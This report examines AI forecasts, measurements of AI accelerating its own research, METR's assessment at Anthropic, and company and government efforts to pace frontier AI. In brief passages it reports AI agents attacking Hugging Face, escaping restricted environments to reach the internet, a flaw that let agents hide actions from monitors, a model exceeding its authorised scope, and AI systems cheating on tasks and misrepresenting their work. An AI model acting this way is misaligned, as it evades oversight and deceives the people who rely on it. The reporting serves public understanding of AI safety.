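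Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put general AI five to ten years away in December 2025, and two to three years away in October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, so his forecasts are harder to treat as plain estimates.

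### What disagreement says about predictability

Murphy and colleagues separated two sources of uncertainty in the panel's forecasts. Each expert is unsure, and the experts also differ from one another. Each source accounted for about half of the total variation, where

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Suppose each expert's forecast of a date has a standard deviation of ten years, and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of ten years. The total standard deviation is then √(100 + 100), or about 14 years. Someone who listens to a single expert will therefore underestimate the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about their own doubts.

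Wide disagreement among informed people suggests that the evidence they share is not enough to determine when general AI will arrive. The disagreement would matter less if outsiders could identify the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify them by tracking whose forecasts were most accurate, but a few years of test scores may not be enough to show who is right about 2040.

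Researchers disagree partly about what AI can already do. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, defining general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed, while 52% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. About 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human involvement, and 35% thought this was between three and 25 years away. The sample is small and may not be typical. These researchers could all examine the same published models, so more time and data might not settle their dispute unless they also agreed on what would count as general AI or self-improvement.

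Uncertainty about when general AI will arrive makes its development harder to steer. A government that planned for 2050 would have no safety law ready if the technology arrived in 2027, while one that hurried to be ready for 2027 might write bad rules for something nobody yet understands. Mowshowitz advises rejecting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that has no fallback if the decisive events come later.

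## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

In November 2026, several forecasters revised their dates because of an 11-week METR study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Until then, outsiders' evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development had come from researchers' tests of AI systems on research tasks and from figures AI companies published about their own work.

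### Research tasks with a score

METR's RE-Bench, released in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on the same machine-learning engineering problems, with the same amount of time. One problem is to make a program run faster on a graphics chip. Tom's Hardware reports that the best agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead at eight hours and scored roughly twice as high as the top agent at 32 hours.

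The agents in that comparison were much weaker than today's, so people may no longer overtake AI after eight hours. The result still shows that the winner can depend on the time limit.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported more recent progress. In one test, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score 15 months later. Replication is part of research, but in this test the paper's human authors have already chosen the question and the method.

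Anthropic also ran an experiment in which AI systems had to find the method themselves. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, describes the problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model trains a stronger one. It stands in for the problem people would face if they had to train AI more capable than themselves. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

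gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60% on a test and the strong student could reach 80% with perfect training. If the student reaches 70% after learning from the weak teacher, the method has recovered half the gap.

Human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The "4x" in the article's title is the ratio of these two scores, not a measure of how much faster the research went. The problem also suited AI agents, because they could use a single number to check whether each idea had worked. Many research questions have no such number, so someone has to judge whether the answer is interesting or even correct.

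Chan and colleagues list other successes. In some situations, AI systems predict better than experts which research ideas will work. In an early demonstration, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where the standard is lower than at the main conference. But AI systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails to solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

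A good score doesn't guarantee that AI will save time. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, METR randomly chose which of their own tasks the programmers could use AI tools for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

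Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is not evidence of how the models of late 2026 affect programmers' speed. Their misjudgement of how much AI helped them is more relevant today, because AI companies still ask their staff to estimate the same thing.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues had already warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that test scores may not reflect how much research AI does in practice. They proposed that companies track other quantities, such as the share of their research and development (R&D) budget that goes to capital instead of labour. Only the companies have that information.

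### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code that Claude wrote, which rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Merged code is code that the company has approved and added to its shared software. The figure does not measure how much the code improved the next model.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

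Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By then, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so in most of it Claude collaborated with people who directed it closely. None of the work had reached AL5, where an AI system would independently find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the AI rater overrates Claude's role, the index will be too high in every month. That bias would not easily explain the rise from under 1% to 26%, unless the rater or the records also changed.

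Other companies describe their use of AI in different terms.

| Company | What it reports | What this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Approved code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Research and development that Claude leads |
| OpenAI | Use in practically all parts of the company | Where staff have AI assistance |
| Google | Use in almost all coding, technical design and work on research ideas | Where staff use AI, to varying degrees |
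| MiniMax, a Chinese developer | A large share of one kind of training research for its M2.7 model | AI's contribution, according to internal tests that nobody has replicated |

These statements don't show which company has automated the most research. A company where every employee asks AI one question a day could truthfully report that its staff use AI everywhere. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an AI system that can advance deep learning and alignment research doesn't help the comparison either, because it concerns what a system will be able to do, not how much work AI does now.

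### More automation without more speed

A company can automate most of its coding and still develop models only slightly faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code faster than people at Anthropic can review it. The company calls this an example of *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

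Here f is the share of the original time that one step took, and s is how many times faster that step has become.

Suppose a project spends 40% of its time writing code, 20% reviewing it and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the project goes only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast. Making the review ten times faster as well would raise the speed-up from 1.6 to about 2.2, and most of the remaining time would then be spent waiting for experiments.

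AI's share of the work can also rise because a company does more work. If people complete 100 tasks and AI leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, AI leads 26% of the total even though people still do everything they did before. The extra tasks may be valuable, or people may have had good reason to skip them.

Finally, if ideas get harder to find, AI might supply the extra research effort needed each year without making progress any faster.

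AI research could accelerate substantially while people still do part of the work. METR made this point in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for overlooking the possibility. METR also found that the staff survey in Anthropic's report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

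### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring the speed of AI research directly requires comparing how quickly models improved before and after AI took on much of the work. METR attempted this comparison at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff numbers, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

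The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that the models' test scores improved about as much in the latest year as in the two years before it.

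Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself says the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

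Much of the evidence for an acceleration comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi; RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") that the public models alone could support a different account, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic published an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and the newer internal models raised that estimate to 1.9.

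Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its findings.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more computing power, but it had also been adding computing power before October 2025. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast on the report, says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

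METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up is much less certain than the speed-up itself. In the 2025 trial, METR could compare tasks done with and without AI. It had no such comparison for Anthropic working without Claude, so it had to rule out other causes and judge how much of the speed-up remained. METR thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

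Even if the staff were right, their answers would be consistent with a twofold speed-up. Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing power gives researchers' work a one-third share of research effort. With the same computing power for experiments, a twelvefold gain in that work multiplies total effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. This result may match METR's estimate by coincidence, since both the one-third share and the twelvefold gain are uncertain.

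Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). By his summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### The twofold threshold

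Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions. AI capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

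In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR examined the public report and a private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

In early November, Anthropic changed its position, saying in the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

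The measurements can't settle this, because the threshold lies within the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of comparison period also matters. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained period. If progress in some earlier period was 20% faster than METR's average, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anthropic's August statement looks weaker than it did at the time, but Cotra's conclusion is also a judgement about uncertain data. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

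Crossing the threshold would not prove that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Claude could have doubled the pace of progress once, with progress then continuing steadily at the new speed. If the loop is compounding, each generation of models should raise the pace again. Rodriguez describes a graph of Anthropic's scores that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which fits either possibility. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 as newer models came in, which is a slight sign of compounding but well within the margin of error.

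In September, Cunningham and colleagues compared an estimated 9% with a threshold of 15%, which also suggested that AI was helping research but not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Their calculation relied on a reported fourfold gain in productivity, so it would need revision if the later twelvefold figure is accurate.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That forecast is about the share of research that Claude leads, which could keep rising even if the pace of research did not.

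### Has anyone observed an intelligence explosion?

A year before METR's assessment, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that there was still no sign of what Good had predicted sixty years earlier. He counted "exactly zero instances" of sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement, and pointed out that people had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

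His main observation is still correct. Anthropic says that it has no area of research where AI works without people, and that its staff use Claude mainly as an assistant. Two years of progress in one year is also well short of an intelligence explosion.

His argument that the pace had not changed is much weaker. He shows a smooth line of falling error from 2012 to 2025, with no bend that would suggest self-improvement. But he calculated the line by applying a scaling law to the growth of computing power, not from the results of actual models, so it would have been smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development. Epoch AI's index, which uses test results, had been rising faster since April 2024.

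El Louadi also argued that an intelligence explosion should make each improvement cheaper, but that companies were spending more for smaller gains. He compared research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. However, the maximum score is 100%, so a model that already gets 85% right cannot gain another 16 points, however much it has improved.

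Rising costs are a better argument against the view that AI was already driving its own progress in 2025 than against the view that it could do so later. In growth models, costs can rise while people do the research, and progress can still accelerate after AI takes over.

He also saw a sign of limits in OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. He said their gains levelled off after two to four additional reasoning steps. This result has little bearing on Good's argument, because a model that thinks longer about a question is not designing its successor.

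El Louadi thinks sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is near. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do useful AI research, so there was no feedback loop to observe. The period since AI began writing most of a company's code is more informative. For Anthropic, that period is little more than a year at most, and the company's progress appears to have sped up during it.

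### What outsiders can check

When a company automates its research, it needs new ways to supervise the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect. That month, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

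Based on these numbers, people now see little of the work directly. Nobody knows how many harmful actions the monitors miss, so the numbers can't be used to judge whether the monitors catch most of them.

Anthropic also reported that, in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Automation may therefore be helping safety research at least as much as other research at Anthropic. However, one week is a small sample, and some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

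Outsiders can check even less of the evidence about speed. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret some of the removed data.

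McCandlish accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but he defended them, arguing that a public explanation of what was driving the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the evidence that would help governments predict the pace of AI development could also make that pace harder to control.

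## Attempts to slow or steer AI development

In 2026 the leading AI companies slowed parts of their own work several times by pausing training, holding back models and moving staff to safety work. Governments mostly asked for information or made voluntary agreements. These decisions are the most direct evidence on whether people can still steer AI development.

### Two pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

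In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded by slowing its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training (work on its most capable models) and shifted resources to safety. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

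A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

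The August pause evidently had not closed every gap, since a model got out again within weeks. Outsiders also cannot tell how well the September repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

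OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so customers waited at most about eight weeks for the next version.

### Anthropic's pledges and delays

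Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that a revised policy dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under that rule, a close race makes a pause less likely even if the danger is the same.

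Anthropic has still slowed down at times. In August it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It also withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

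On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay, postponing pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

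UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. The company has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Its smaller research projects continue, and it released two new models on 9 November.

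### How much time a delay buys

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, the delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive because of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while the big training run waits, so the run can start in January with better methods. Amodei accepts that this will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

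Both men could be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead while giving everyone else very little extra time. At the current pace, even stopping all research for six weeks every year would have a limited effect. If Anthropic did so and progressed at 1.9 times its pre-October 2025 pace for the other 46 weeks, its average pace over the year would still be about 1.7 times the earlier one.

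Amodei announced a second measure that addresses the feedback loop more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. He wants Congress to require a longer wait from every leading company, initially 60 to 90 days.

A waiting period lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation takes three months and doubles the quality of AI, quality rises 16-fold in a year. Adding 14 days to each generation reduces this to about 11-fold, and adding 90 days to about fourfold. This arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because a company can continue its research with the previous model while it waits.

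Lifland's model predicts that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the longer delays assume that the waiting rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

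### Calls to slow down together

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and influence to its rivals, so many people in the industry have asked for a common rule. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, was signed by 1,171 people who work at leading AI companies. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

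By August the field seemed to have slowed without a formal agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared this to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the lack of an agreement made the comparison imperfect. Motor racing also has officials who punish drivers for ignoring the flag.

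In a post of 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and expected such slowdowns "to become commonplace" until the industry had agreed on shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. Those standards do not exist yet. OpenAI began its second pause two weeks after the post.

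Six days after Pachocki's post, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI companies would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

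Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 would not have achieved much. Models at that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could not have used the pause to study those problems. They can do so now, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. No company has paused for nearly that long.

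Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

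In November OpenAI made its own proposals. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. OpenAI also published how the *perplexity* of its models had changed, and proposed using this measure to pace development. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's error in predicting the next word, so it is convenient for setting limits but a poor guide to what a model can do. A limit on pretraining perplexity would also miss improvements from later training.

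### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The table shows whether companies must obey each measure or can abandon it, and whether the measure changes the pace of development or only gives people more information about it.

| Measure | Binding? | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own pauses and waiting periods | No | Slow one company |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Provide information only |
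| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Provides for internal controls and outside auditors |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | No | Provides information only |
| State laws in California and New York | Yes (New York's from January 2027) | Mostly provide information |
| European Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act | Yes | Can keep a model off the European market |
| US export controls on advanced chips | Yes | Slow Chinese companies |
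| Amodei's proposed 60–90-day wait | Only if Congress makes it law | Would slow all leading American companies |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up the incident channel and hold talks on advanced AI. The channel and talks could help each government learn of an accident in time to respond, and perhaps build some trust, but neither country promised to slow down.

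The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the European Union, evaluate the models, and have dangerous ones withdrawn from the market. It can fine companies that refuse. Losing European customers would be expensive, but a company could still use the model for its own research in California. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting rules, including European and American ones, either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which figures companies must report.

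So far, binding rules mainly affect what American companies disclose and sell, and the companies still decide for themselves how fast to do research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law to change this. Besides the waiting period, the law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a company from training or using a model that reaches certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

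Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports two further parts of the proposal, which would still let states pass stricter laws and would keep a company liable for harm it caused through carelessness even if it obeyed the federal rules. Both writers think liability alone would not be enough, since a company can pay for a hospital's damaged computers but could not compensate the world for a permanent loss of control.

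Lifland supports much of the plan, including the waiting period, but doubts that officials can judge whether safety has kept up with capability. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safety. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the limit would restrict the number of these systems as well as their experiments. But more efficient software would gradually let the same chips do more research, so officials would have to lower the limit to keep the pace constant.

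### Steering an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion starts, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once it was under way. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, so their proposals do not commit the AI companies that employ some of them.

They first propose requiring companies to tell governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, and how they supervise AI systems that make important research decisions. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate the returns to research effort, r, more accurately, so the reports would improve prediction as well as supervision.

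The second proposal is to place auditors inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and federal examiners supervise large banks similarly. An auditor who sees the work every day can notice a problem that a company would leave out of a report. But auditors can slow development only if somebody has the power to act on their findings.

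Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. For example, a regulator could allow a company's best model to gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent trend, and forbid the company from using a model above that limit until the next period. Officials would not need to predict when an intelligence explosion will begin, because the limit would take effect whenever progress became too fast.

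Regulators would need a reliable measurement to enforce a limit on AI development. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, and a company close to its limit would have reason to prefer the harness that gave the lower score. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed its own threshold. With measurements like these, a regulator would have to choose between restricting a company that might be within the limit and waiting while the company might be far above it.

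Other proposals cover what to do if prevention fails. Companies could run automated research on networks not connected to the internet, and data-centre operators could prepare to shut down particular research projects in an emergency. Governments could rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games and tell one another in advance how they would respond to a rival that started one.

Governments can also steer the direction of research without changing its overall speed. Chan and colleagues suggest tax incentives, prizes and free computing power for work on AI safety and neglected diseases. They cite *Steering Technological Progress* (2026), in which the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that governments should favour innovations that increase demand for labour, especially where welfare systems are weak. Such steering at first becomes more useful as machines make labour less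 valuable, but past a certain point it becomes less useful, and Korinek and Stiglitz recommend redistributing income instead.

Steering innovation toward helping workers rather than replacing them requires some foresight. Officials would have to judge an innovation's effect before it spreads, and general AI would give them less time to do so. Subsidizing a broad goal, such as treating a neglected disease, requires less foresight because officials can pay for results without predicting which invention will produce them.

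### Abuse of power and the cost of delay

A government could use its power to stop dangerous research against research it dislikes. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, which might then gain the kind of decisive lead the rules are meant to prevent. Amodei would require a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to avoid secret or arbitrary decisions. Fixed numerical limits leave officials less room for favouritism, but companies can find ways around them more easily.

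Delaying AI could also lead to deaths, because AI might speed up medical discoveries. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a waiting period postponed this by five months, about 12.5 million more people would die. With some eight billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than that if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.16 percentage points.

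The calculation shows why people who take extinction seriously readily accept delay. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of human power was 10%, about 60 times the break-even figure. But nobody has shown that a five-month delay would reduce the risk by even 0.16 percentage points. The effect of a delay depends on what researchers do with the time and whether less careful developers overtake them.

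### Would rivals slow down too?

American officials worry about China more than any other rival. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They do this by learning from the outputs of American models, copying methods that others have proved to work, and sometimes getting secrets from spies.

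If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of this advantage. According to the article, limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would likely shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before releasing models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait for new models to learn from. However, holding back finished models does not slow research inside the companies that made them.

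These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down modestly on its own and still keep its lead. By Lifland's figures, the 60-to-90-day wait would set it back roughly two to five months, which is less than the current gap. But Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take, which neither can show from past experience.

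An agreement would also need *verification*, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Chan and colleagues recommend developing methods for this now, so that they are ready if governments agree to slow down.

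The same difficulty arises within one country. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining its next model, and that only the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, and so which projects are exempt from the 14-day wait. The essay concedes that the company probably postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement would be illegal. Embedded evaluators could check such claims if Anthropic showed them its plans and let them publish their findings.

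### Two readings of the pauses

An optimist could point out that every attempt to stop succeeded. OpenAI halted the training and internal use of its most valuable models for 11 days, and neither its dependence on AI nor the systems themselves prevented the halt. It used the time to find and repair faults. Anthropic gave up several months of sales from Mythos, and its shares still rose 15.9% on the day it announced the latest delay, although funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining major stock indexes.

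A pessimist would reply that the companies have mostly chosen pauses that did not set them back much. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days and did not cover all its work. The companies also face many more problems than they have paused for. *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused harm.

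The pauses are good evidence that people can still switch off training, though in some loss-of-control scenarios they could not do so with more advanced systems. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will stop training when they would lose their position by doing so. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that it would hesitate, but its decision to hold back Mythos shows that it will sometimes accept a large loss. Amodei thinks only a law can make all companies comply.

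Amodei has promised that Anthropic will delay pretraining again if its safety work falls short in January. OpenAI and Google might continue to train during that delay. If they do, extending the pause for a long time would be much stronger evidence of restraint than ending it on schedule.
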